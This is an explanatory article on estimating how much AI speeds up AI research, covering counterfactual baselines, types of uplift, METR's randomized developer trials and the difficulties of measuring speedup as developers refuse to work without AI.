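# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research against a human-only baseline

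## What is a research speedup, and what is it compared with?

AI companies now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones, including writing code, launching experiments and analyzing results. A research speedup, or speedup multiplier, is the factor by which this help makes research go faster than it would have gone with people working alone. At a speedup of 2x, a company does in six months what would otherwise have taken a year. The multiplier is the company's actual pace divided by the pace it would have kept over the same months without AI. A company can try to measure its actual pace, but the pace without AI, which economists call a counterfactual baseline, never occurred and has to be estimated.

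The most discussed recent figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the main result as a rough doubling of the pace at which Anthropic's models improve.

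AI companies use figures like this in their safety thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July 2026. Forecasters need a multiplier to turn years of human research into calendar dates. Strategists who propose deterring a rival state from automating its AI research would need a way to tell how far the automation has gone.

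### One task, done once

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in two hours with an AI assistant. To know how much time the assistant saved, we would need to know how long the same programmer would have taken without it, and we can't observe that. Having the programmer fix the bug again without AI wouldn't help, because they now know the answer. Timing a colleague on the same bug is not much better, since the colleague may be faster or slower for reasons unrelated to AI.

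The problem becomes manageable over many tasks. Suppose a programmer has 200 bugs to fix, and a coin toss decides for each one whether they may use AI. Hard and easy bugs, and good and bad days, will be split roughly equally between the two groups, and more evenly as the number of tasks grows. The average time for the bugs fixed without AI is then a fair estimate of how long the other bugs would have taken on average without it. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the average effect of AI, although the missing time for any single bug remains unknown. Experiments of this kind are called uplift trials. METR ran one in early 2025, and Thomas Kwa (2026) describes it as randomizing which of their coding issues open-source developers could use AI on.

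A laboratory such as Anthropic has no human-only copy to serve as a baseline for 2026. Its managers could in principle take AI away from a randomly chosen half of their teams, but the teams share code, findings and chips. Teams without AI would still use tools that AI had built for other teams, which would make the measured gap too small. They might also lose chips to the faster teams, which would make it too large. Comparing whole companies does not help either, because there are only a handful at the frontier, they differ in almost everything, and all of them use AI.

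Adding up the effects on individual tasks or people doesn't solve this problem. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of technical workers, acknowledges that even a correct figure for each person's gain would be only a proxy for the effect on AI progress. That figure would leave out changes in how a company organizes itself and any research that AI does on its own.

### The choice of baseline

"Without AI" can mean several things. The most literal meaning is no AI at all, but it is hard to imagine a leading lab working that way. Labs use existing models to produce and grade the training data for new ones. A baseline that keeps those uses isn't really without AI, but removing them along with coding assistants might rule out some current training methods, and the multiplier could then be very large.

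Another option is to compare against researchers using the AI tools of a given year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, defines its multiplier as the number of weeks of work without any post-2024 AI that would bring as much algorithmic progress as one week with the newer AI. Researchers can probably imagine working with a recent year's tools more easily than working without AI, so this multiplier is easier to estimate. However, it leaves out whatever the 2024 tools were already contributing.

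Some experiments use an older model as the baseline. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8x. This is the gain from switching models, and it doesn't include any speedup Opus 4.6 gives over working without AI.

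The remaining candidate is a lab's own past pace. Its great advantage is that it happened and somebody may have recorded it, but it is only a stand-in for the pace the lab would have now without AI. If the lab was already getting help from AI in the earlier period, the baseline is too high and the multiplier understates AI's total effect. The multiplier can also overstate the effect if the lab has since hired more people and bought more chips, because part of the acceleration would have happened anyway.

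The speedup can vary widely depending on the baseline. Suppose a lab makes 30 units of progress this year. With the same staff and chips, it would have made 10 without AI and 12 with only the AI of 2024. It made 15 last year, with some AI help, and 6 in 2021, when it was a much smaller company. The speedup is 3x against no AI, 2.5x against the AI of 2024, 2x against last year and 5x against 2021. All four figures are correct, but only the 3x measures how much faster the lab is than its people would be without AI.

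Baselines also tend to get lost when results are repeated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's result as about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x. Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports only that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago. These comparisons may be roughly equivalent if the earlier pace was steady, but none of them uses people working without AI as the baseline.

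There is a similar slip in reports of Anthropic's statement that its engineers now merge eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa gives the reference period as 2021 to 2024, while Tom's Hardware gives it as 2021 to 2025. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, because by Kwa's account output per person had already reached 2.5 times the 2021 to 2024 level by the end of that year.

### Six quantities that get confused

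Even when people agree on the baseline, they measure different things against it. In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described four notions of "productivity uplift" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and distinguished all of them from the speed of research and of AI progress as a whole. He was responding to a 4x figure that Anthropic had published for its Mythos Preview model without making clear what the figure meant.

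| Quantity | What one has to imagine or count |
|---|---|
| Labor uplift (Greenblatt's "serial labor acceleration") | The staff lose AI but do everything X times faster. At what X is the company equally productive? |
| Gain from adding staff ("parallel labor acceleration") | The company loses AI but becomes X times larger, with similar people. At what X is it equally productive? |
| Slowdown on last week's work ("current work acceleration") | The company repeats last week's work without AI. How many times longer does it take? |
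| Share of work done by AI | A count, such as the fraction of lines of code that AI wrote |
| Research speedup | How many times faster the research advances with AI, given the computing power available for experiments |
| Progress speedup | How many times faster AI capabilities improve, counting larger training runs as well as research |

Labor uplift covers meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Cotra compares a labor uplift of 10x to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. This would speed up research far more than having ten times the staff, because people working together have to divide the work, explain it to one another and wait for each other's results. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much by hiring any number of people. So the same AI help should give a larger number when measured as extra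 staff than when measured as extra speed.

METR's survey asked people how long last month's work would have taken them without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. METR expected the answers about copies to be larger because of diminishing returns to extra people, but they were not clearly larger. Those diminishing returns are hard to dispute, so a likely explanation is that many respondents did not distinguish between the two questions.

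The share of work done by AI is the easiest of the six to count but the hardest to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. That would make the company five times as productive only if people would otherwise have written all the same code by hand, directing and checking the AI took no time, and nothing but code mattered. Greenblatt thinks AI doing 90% of the work could be much less useful than a 10x labor uplift, and saw no easy way to convert one figure into the other.

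Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and writing the code for a training experiment faster does not make the experiment run faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that speeds up coding about 100 times. Their best guess is that it would make algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Progress speedup is usually lower still, because some of the improvement in AI comes from using more computing power in the final training run, and faster researchers do not by themselves make that run larger.

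The same effect of AI on research can therefore be accurately reported as several different numbers. By Greenblatt's rough estimates, a labor uplift of 4x would mean a research speedup of about 2.15x and a progress speedup of about 1.75x. Starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, Kwa gets a labor uplift of about 2.8x under simple assumptions and a research speedup of about 1.77x. These conversions rest on guesses about how far computing power can substitute for labor. Greenblatt's own guess for the labor uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, well below the published 4x. Without knowing what Anthropic's staff had in mind, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from disagreement about the facts and how much from a difference of definition.

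### A 40-hour week

Comparing work done with and without AI is also hard because people change what they do when some of their work takes less time. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and AI then makes coding five times faster but leaves the rest unchanged.

With AI, the old week's work takes 20/5 + 20 = 24 hours instead of 40, so the engineer is 40/24, or 1.67, times as fast. But the engineer still works 40 hours a week. Suppose those hours are split as before. The 20 hours of coding with AI yield what once took 100 hours, so with the other 20 hours, the new week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI. By this measure, the engineer is 120/40, or 3, times as fast.

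Both figures are speed gains: each says how much less time a given list of tasks takes with AI. They differ because the lists differ. What a lab would rather know is the value gain, meaning how much more useful work the engineer gets done in the same 40 hours. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, argues that the value gain normally lies between the two:

speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

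With AI, the engineer could do 1.67 times the old mix of work in a week. Any other mix the engineer chooses must be at least as valuable as that, so the value gain is at least 1.67x. Before AI, the engineer could have done a third of the new mix in 40 hours but preferred a different mix. The old week was therefore worth at least a third of the new one, so the value gain is at most 3x. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) states the conditions for these bounds: people divide their time so as to get the most value from it, and scaling up every kind of output by some factor scales up the value by the same factor. The bounds are a standard result about price indices, where economists have the same problem measuring how much a shopper gains when one product becomes cheaper and the shopper buys more of it.

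For the same fivefold speedup at coding, the value gain depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. METR's note works through a case with the same proportions, in which value is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. Code goes up fivefold and other work doesn't change, so value rises by the square root of 5, or 2.24x. If instead every piece of code were useless without a matching piece of other work, the engineer would keep to the old mix and the value gain would be 1.67x. At the opposite extreme, if the code that used to take an hour could fully replace an hour of any other work, the engineer would only code and the value gain would be 5x. The speed gain on new tasks would also be 5x, because the new week would be all coding.

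The upper bound can be almost useless. Cunningham and Whitfill use the name "Cadillac tasks" for things people do in quantity only because AI has made them easy. One of the two began building personal apps once a Claude model could produce a working one in a single attempt. This reduced months of effort to minutes, but not having built the apps before suggests that they were never worth much. In an example from METR's survey report, somebody spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI speeds up nothing else, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without it, a speed gain of 3.9x. The gain in value is the value of the website minus the value of what those four hours would otherwise have produced.

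The 349 technical workers METR surveyed between February and April 2026 reported a median speed gain of 3x and a median value gain of between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a wider gap between speed and value.

Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because a trial that times tasks measures the speed gain on the tasks people bring to it. In a later METR trial, some developers said they had attempted different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents, choosing ones that suited the AI. METR (2026) warned that the time differences in that trial might therefore not correspond to differences in value.

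## Did AI tools speed up programmers in randomized trials?

Most randomized trials of AI coding tools have found that programmers get more done with them. The best-known exception is a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers worked on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, although they believed that it had saved them time.

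### METR's trial of early 2025

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do.

Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that looked likely to take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin toss for each task decided whether they could use AI on it. If developers had known the outcome while drawing up the list, they might have picked tasks that suited the AI, and the two groups of tasks would not have been comparable.

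On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search and edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They usually recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

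The simplest way to compare the two groups is to divide one average time by the other. By that measure, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But the coin tosses had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group: developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

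Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI. With logarithms, a doubling counts the same for a ten-minute task as for a two-hour one. For tasks the developer expected to take equally long, e^β − 1 is the percentage change in time when AI is allowed. A β of about 0.17 gives the 19% slowdown. Developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so access to AI could not have influenced the forecasts.

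The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. As a speedup multiplier, the central estimate is 0.84x, with a range from about 0.72x to 0.98x. These estimates measure the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which is slightly different from the effect of using it, because in about 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that METR labeled, the developer never prompted an AI model.

Developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They thought they had worked at 1.25x their speed without AI, when the actual figure was 0.84x. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

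The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast a time saving of a third or more. But they misjudged AI's average effect, which is what a lab asks about when it surveys its staff on their speedup.

### Why were the developers slower?

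It is odd that access to AI could slow the developers down, since they were free to stop using it whenever it got in the way. Their optimism about AI partly explains the slowdown, because people who think a tool is saving them time have no reason to stop using it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found supporting evidence for five, including this one.

Another is that the developers knew their projects so well that they had little need of help. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with. One developer, who was using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that an agent could never do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code. (These are self-reports, of the kind that the trial gives us reason to doubt, but they fit the measured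 pattern.)

The remaining three explanations concern the AI and the code it worked on. The projects were large and about ten years old on average, and developers said that the AI performed poorly on such complex code. It also lacked contributors' unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay for the sake of older software. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They also spent time prompting the AI and were idle for somewhat longer.

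One participant maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. The developer did 19 tasks over a month of weekends, about half of them with AI. When Cursor's agent wrote tests, it kept breaking the project's conventions despite many examples in neighboring folders, so the developer had to check its work and rewrite the prompt. The agent also did poorly at turning published web browser standards into code. One task with AI took more than four hours against a forecast of 30 minutes, and the developer wondered whether the random assignment had been unlucky. But forecasts for tasks without AI were also wrong, some too high and others too low, so only the averages mean much. The developer found it more fun to get the agent to do repetitive work than to do it by hand, which may be one reason slower work can feel faster.

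Several objections to the trial remain open. People who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part, since they would have had to give it up on half their tasks. One participant said afterwards that this would discourage them from joining a future trial, and METR did have this problem when it repeated the trial later in 2025. Developers might also have worked more thoroughly when they had AI. On those tasks they wrote 47% more code for each hour the work was forecast to take, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the developers who reported that their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

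A more common objection is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found no improvement over the first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and counting both together reduces the apparent gain from roughly 25% to about zero. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about expert users, because it included only two.

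The main result holds up well under other ways of handling the data. Becker and colleagues find a 25% slowdown when they measure time by the length of the screen recordings, compared with 24% from reported times on the same tasks. The slowdown is 21% when they include only developers who finished everything they had committed to. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review by the end of the study, but even extreme assumptions about the missing review time give a slowdown between 14% and 23%. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings of tasks where developers had agreed not to use AI.

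The small number of developers is a bigger worry. The confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as the sample, which is reasonable if we only want to know about these 16 people. To generalize to similar developers, we also have to account for chance in who signed up. The original interval only just excluded zero, and it became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks. We can therefore be much more confident that these developers did not gain the 20% they thought they had than that AI slowed similar developers by any particular amount.

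### Trials that found gains

The largest gain comes from an early experiment with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers from the freelancing site Upwork to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The programmers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, so they were about 2.3 times as fast. About half of the participants earned less than $10,000 a year. Becker and colleagues point out that such a task is unlike most software work and that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

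Google ran a more demanding trial in the summer of 2024, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The company asked 96 of its engineers to add a logging service to ten existing files they had not seen before. Half of the engineers had three AI features switched on, and half had them switched off. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjustment for seniority and similar factors, the estimated reduction in time was 21%, but the confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so this estimate is not statistically significant.

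The biggest trials measured ordinary work over several months. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. The companies randomly chose which developers got access to Copilot first. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, each reviewed by a colleague before it is added.

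Many developers with access to Copilot ignored it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would therefore understate Copilot's effect on its users, but comparing users with non-users would lose the benefit of random assignment, because keen developers choose to use it. The standard solution is to divide the difference in output between the randomly assigned groups by the difference in their use of the tool. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests. Access had raised average use by only about 18 percentage points, so the implied gain for a user is 3.9/0.18, or roughly 22%. Scaling up the effect also scales up the noise, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

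With more months of data and all three companies, Cui and colleagues estimate a gain of 26%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates by company are 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is statistically significant. Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. A rough analysis of the remaining data suggests a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very large margin of error, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

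| Trial | People and work | AI tools | Measure | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Copilot experiment | 95 freelancers writing a small program from scratch | Early Copilot | Time to finish | 2.3x |
| Google | 96 engineers on one set task in unfamiliar code | Google's own, mid-2024 | Time to finish | 1.27x |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a manufacturer | 4,867 developers doing their normal work | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Pull requests per week | 1.26x |
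| METR | 16 developers on 246 tasks in code they knew well | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Time on tasks listed in advance | 0.84x |

Not every early study found a clear gain. *Lost at C* (2022) describes a study by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which programmers finished slightly sooner with Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What explains the difference?

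Better tools can't explain the difference in results, because METR's participants had the most capable AI of the four groups. Chance isn't a very good explanation either, because METR's interval of 0.72x to 0.98x barely overlaps with Google's of 0.97x to 1.67x.

The most plausible explanation is how well people knew the code. AI can reduce the time programmers spend looking things up when they start from nothing or from ten unfamiliar files, but METR's developers already knew where everything was. Familiarity with the code is different from general programming experience, on which the evidence is mixed. At Microsoft, recent hires gained 27% to 39% on various measures of output, while longer-serving developers gained 8% to 13%. At Google, senior engineers seemed if anything to gain more than junior ones. Neither difference is statistically significant. Familiarity could account for both patterns,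 because recent hires at Microsoft were new to the code as well as less experienced, while everyone in the Google trial was new to the code.

The standard of work matters too. The web server and Google's logging service only had to pass their tests, while METR's developers had to satisfy reviewers who cared about style, documentation and compatibility with old code. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of a task right on some of the same projects, while leaving out documentation or important tests. Such code would score well on many benchmarks, but a developer would still have to add what was missing.

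The trials also measured output differently. METR fixed the list of tasks in advance and timed them, so a developer could not look more productive by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The company trials counted pull requests, and a developer with Copilot might submit more of them without getting more done. Cui and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. They also found that reviewers at Microsoft approved a higher share of the changes, although the share of software builds that succeeded at Accenture fell by 17%. I do not expect agreement on a better measure soon. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on coding assistants, with a typical study using about five.

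### Newer tools

Programmers now give whole tasks to agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves. There is still little randomized evidence on these tools, and much of it doesn't compare using them with working without AI.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe, randomly giving them either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Those with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to extend the game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group was no quicker at this, and its results were worse after adjustment for its better starting code. If the same is true of professionals, a trial that times single tasks will overstate the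 benefit of agents, because some of the harm comes later, when somebody has to change code that nobody fully understands.

A much smaller study, Fares and Herbold's *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), found a speedup only on highly repetitive code. Fares and Herbold watched four programmers of industrial robots work with and without an agent on two days, eight weeks apart. Because the firm's data was confidential, the agent had to run on a local server with a freely downloadable model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Results with the agent were better on the second day, but Fares and Herbold had reconfigured it in between. We can't learn much about other programmers from four people in an unusual specialty, but their results do show that using the newest kind of tool doesn't guarantee a speedup.

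The evidence from large companies is more favorable but not randomized. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI between January and April 2026. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either tool to predict what the adopters would have done without them. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval of about 15% to 34%. The researchers found no effect when they reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, so adopters were probably not pulling ahead already. Engineers may still have taken up the tools just as they got busier. Microsoft's engineers had also used Copilot in their code editors for years, so the 24% is what agents added to a baseline that already included AI.

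Such gains may not last. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor added 28.6% more lines of code on average, but their speed rose only in the first two months, while their code became more complex and stayed that way. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that gains with the newer tools did not fade over four months.

None of this contradicts METR's result, which is about early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code extremely well. Becker and colleagues expected that faster and more reliable AI could speed up the same developers on the same projects. The models in their trial are now several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed today. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured may be more likely to persist, because it depends on people as much as on tools.

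### From programming to AI research

METR ran the trial partly to learn when AI might start to speed up AI research, and told the developers this when recruiting them. Research at an AI lab involves a lot of programming, often by people who know their code as well as METR's participants knew theirs. But much research code is probably short and disposable, more like the web server in the Copilot experiment. It's unclear which trial a lab most resembles, even in its programming alone.

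A larger problem is that in these trials, somebody has already decided that the bug is worth fixing or the feature worth adding. A researcher has to decide which of many possible experiments to run, and a good choice can save weeks. A trial that times set tasks won't measure the benefit if AI improves those choices, or the harm if AI makes experiments so easy to set up that researchers run more bad ones.

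Experiments also take time to run. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing the code for a training experiment that then runs for five days. An AI that halves the coding time would show a 2x speedup in a trial, but the result would arrive after six days instead of seven, a 1.17x speedup. The researcher could use the five days to prepare another experiment, but would need chips to run it on.

Timing single tasks can also hide a speedup, because a programmer using agents can supervise several jobs at once. Suppose three jobs would take two hours each by hand, but a programmer using agents runs them in parallel and finishes all three after three hours. Each job takes 50% longer, but the programmer does six hours' work in three. METR's trial did not forbid this, but developers had little chance to do it with the tools of early 2025.

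Gains also seem to be smaller for finished products than for individual pieces of code. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Demirer and colleagues found that AI coding tools increased the number of individual code changes more than the number of projects or releases. The equivalent for a lab would be a larger increase in experiments than in useful findings.

The obvious remedy would be to randomize whole research projects, from the choice of idea to the final result. METR's eight-hour contest to speed up a training script was a small step in this direction, but METR set the goal in advance. With full projects, sample size would be a serious problem. METR needed 246 tasks to get an interval from 2% to 39% more time. If a lab ran the same trial on 25 projects, and their length was as easy to forecast as that of a two-hour bug fix, the same average result would have an interval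 from about 27% less time to 93% more. Research projects are surely harder to forecast than bug fixes, so the real interval would be wider. To get a useful answer, a lab would need hundreds of projects and have to persuade its researchers to do about half of them without AI.

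## What can be measured when people will not work without AI?

A trial of AI's effect needs people who will do some of their work without it, and they are becoming hard to find. METR found this when it tried to repeat its early-2025 trial, in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower. The new trial began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new trial's data did not reliably show how much AI was helping, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

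### METR's second trial

Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and together submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

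With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (95% interval from 15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

Based on the first trial, we would have expected the opposite ranking. Deep knowledge of large, old projects seemed to be one of the main reasons AI had not helped, so people working on smaller, newer projects should have gained more. But the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may well be due to chance.

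Some posts nevertheless presented the trial as proof of the larger figure, an 18% productivity boost, which comes from ten people. Bowley (2026) warned readers about these posts in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this on conversations with participants and regards the trial data as very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models speed developers up materially, although it calls the trial method "now unreliable".

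### What went missing from the data

Some developers refused to take part, and a growing share told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them and let them choose the tasks. One participant compared working the old way to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI. But it had cut the pay from $150 an hour at the same time, so we can't tell how many would have taken part at the old rate.

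A developer's refusal to work without AI is some evidence that AI is useful, but weak evidence that it speeds up the work. The developer would rather give up the money than the AI, but this may be because AI makes the work more pleasant or because the developer overestimates the time it saves, as those in the first trial did. In a later survey, METR asked technical workers how much money they would hypothetically want in return for giving up their AI tools. Their answers measure how much they value the tools, but are weak evidence of a speedup for the same reasons.

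Other developers took part but withheld some tasks. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had done this because they did not want to do those tasks without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose they have 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, so the average saving is (70 × 5 + 30 × 60)/100 = 21.5%. If the developers withhold 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining 80 is (70 × 5 + 10 × 60)/80, or about 12%. Randomly assigning the remaining tasks doesn't correct this, and a trial with thousands of such tasks would give a precise estimate of about 12%. The results wouldn't reveal the error, because the data would not include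 the withheld tasks.

Refusing and withholding both happen before tasks are randomly assigned, so the comparison is still fair but covers an unrepresentative set of tasks. Abandoning tasks after assignment can make the comparison itself unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the ones they complete without it will be easier than the ones they complete with it, and AI will look less useful than it is. Adjusting for the developers' own time forecasts helps only where they foresaw which tasks would be slow.

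The time records also became hard to interpret, because developers often worked on other tasks while an agent was running. Suppose a bug takes an hour to fix by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, does other work for 50 minutes, and then checks the result for 15 minutes. The fix took 75 minutes from start to finish but only 25 minutes of the developer's attention. One person might report this as a 25% slowdown and another as a 2.4x speedup. With several agents running at once, the developer also has to decide which task to count each minute toward.

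METR considered this timing problem and differences in quality less severe than the missing developers and tasks. Quality differed because some developers wrote more documentation or tests under one condition than the other.

### How far off could the estimate be?

METR believes its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. It adds that the selection effects seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

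The blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, 5% on the other tasks, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which raised the estimated saving to about 20%.

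TFD chose values that lean toward a large speedup and does not offer 20% as a best guess. Its assumption that half the tasks are missing is generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, and each may have withheld only a few. But this method can fill the gap only with the kinds of task that developers were willing to submit. If they withheld the tasks that AI speeds up tenfold, nothing in the sample resembles the missing tasks.

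By a cruder calculation, if the new recruits withheld a third of their work, and AI would have saved 90% of the time on that third compared with the 4% it saved on the rest, the average saving would be about 33%, a speedup of 1.5x. For the speedup to reach 3x, the median that technical workers reported in METR's survey a few months later, the recruits would have had to withhold nearly three quarters of their work. The survey covered different people and somewhat newer tools, but withheld tasks alone seem unlikely to explain the gap.

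The 90% may overstate the benefit, since developers may take on tasks with AI that they would never have done by hand. The tasks people will still do by hand are probably closer to the work they did before AI. The value gain is normally at least as large as the speed gain on that older work, so a trial that lacks the newer tasks may be less misleading about value than about speed.

### Other ways to run the trial

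One of several changes METR has proposed is to run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Developers who won't give up AI on half their tasks for months might agree to do so for a few days, and they would be more likely to finish what they started. But a trial of a few days only has room for short tasks, and developers can put off jobs that suit AI until the trial is over. The trial would also end before anyone had to maintain the code.

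Another option is to randomize people, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then don't risk losing AI on a task by submitting it, so they have much less reason to withhold tasks. Researchers could also compare everything each person produced over the period, without dividing hours between agents, although they would need a good measure of output. METR expects more people to refuse under this design, because they might have to work without AI the whole time.

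Randomizing people also makes the result less precise. Differences between fast and slow developers largely cancel out when each developer works both with and without AI, but when each works only one way, the result depends on who lands in which group. Suppose speeds on comparable tasks vary so much that a developer one standard deviation above average is 1.65 times as fast as an average one. With 57 developers split into two groups, an AI that had no effect could appear to cut task time by 23% or raise it by 30%. Giving each developer more tasks would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from differences between developers.

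METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of how developers work with AI, neither of which requires anyone to work without AI. Its remaining experimental option is to give everyone the same task.

### Fixed tasks

Participants given a fixed task cannot choose work that suits the AI or hold such work back. The early Copilot experiment and Google's trial both used this design. But participants also lose the advantage of working on their own projects, so fixed tasks may make AI look more useful than it is to people who know their code well.

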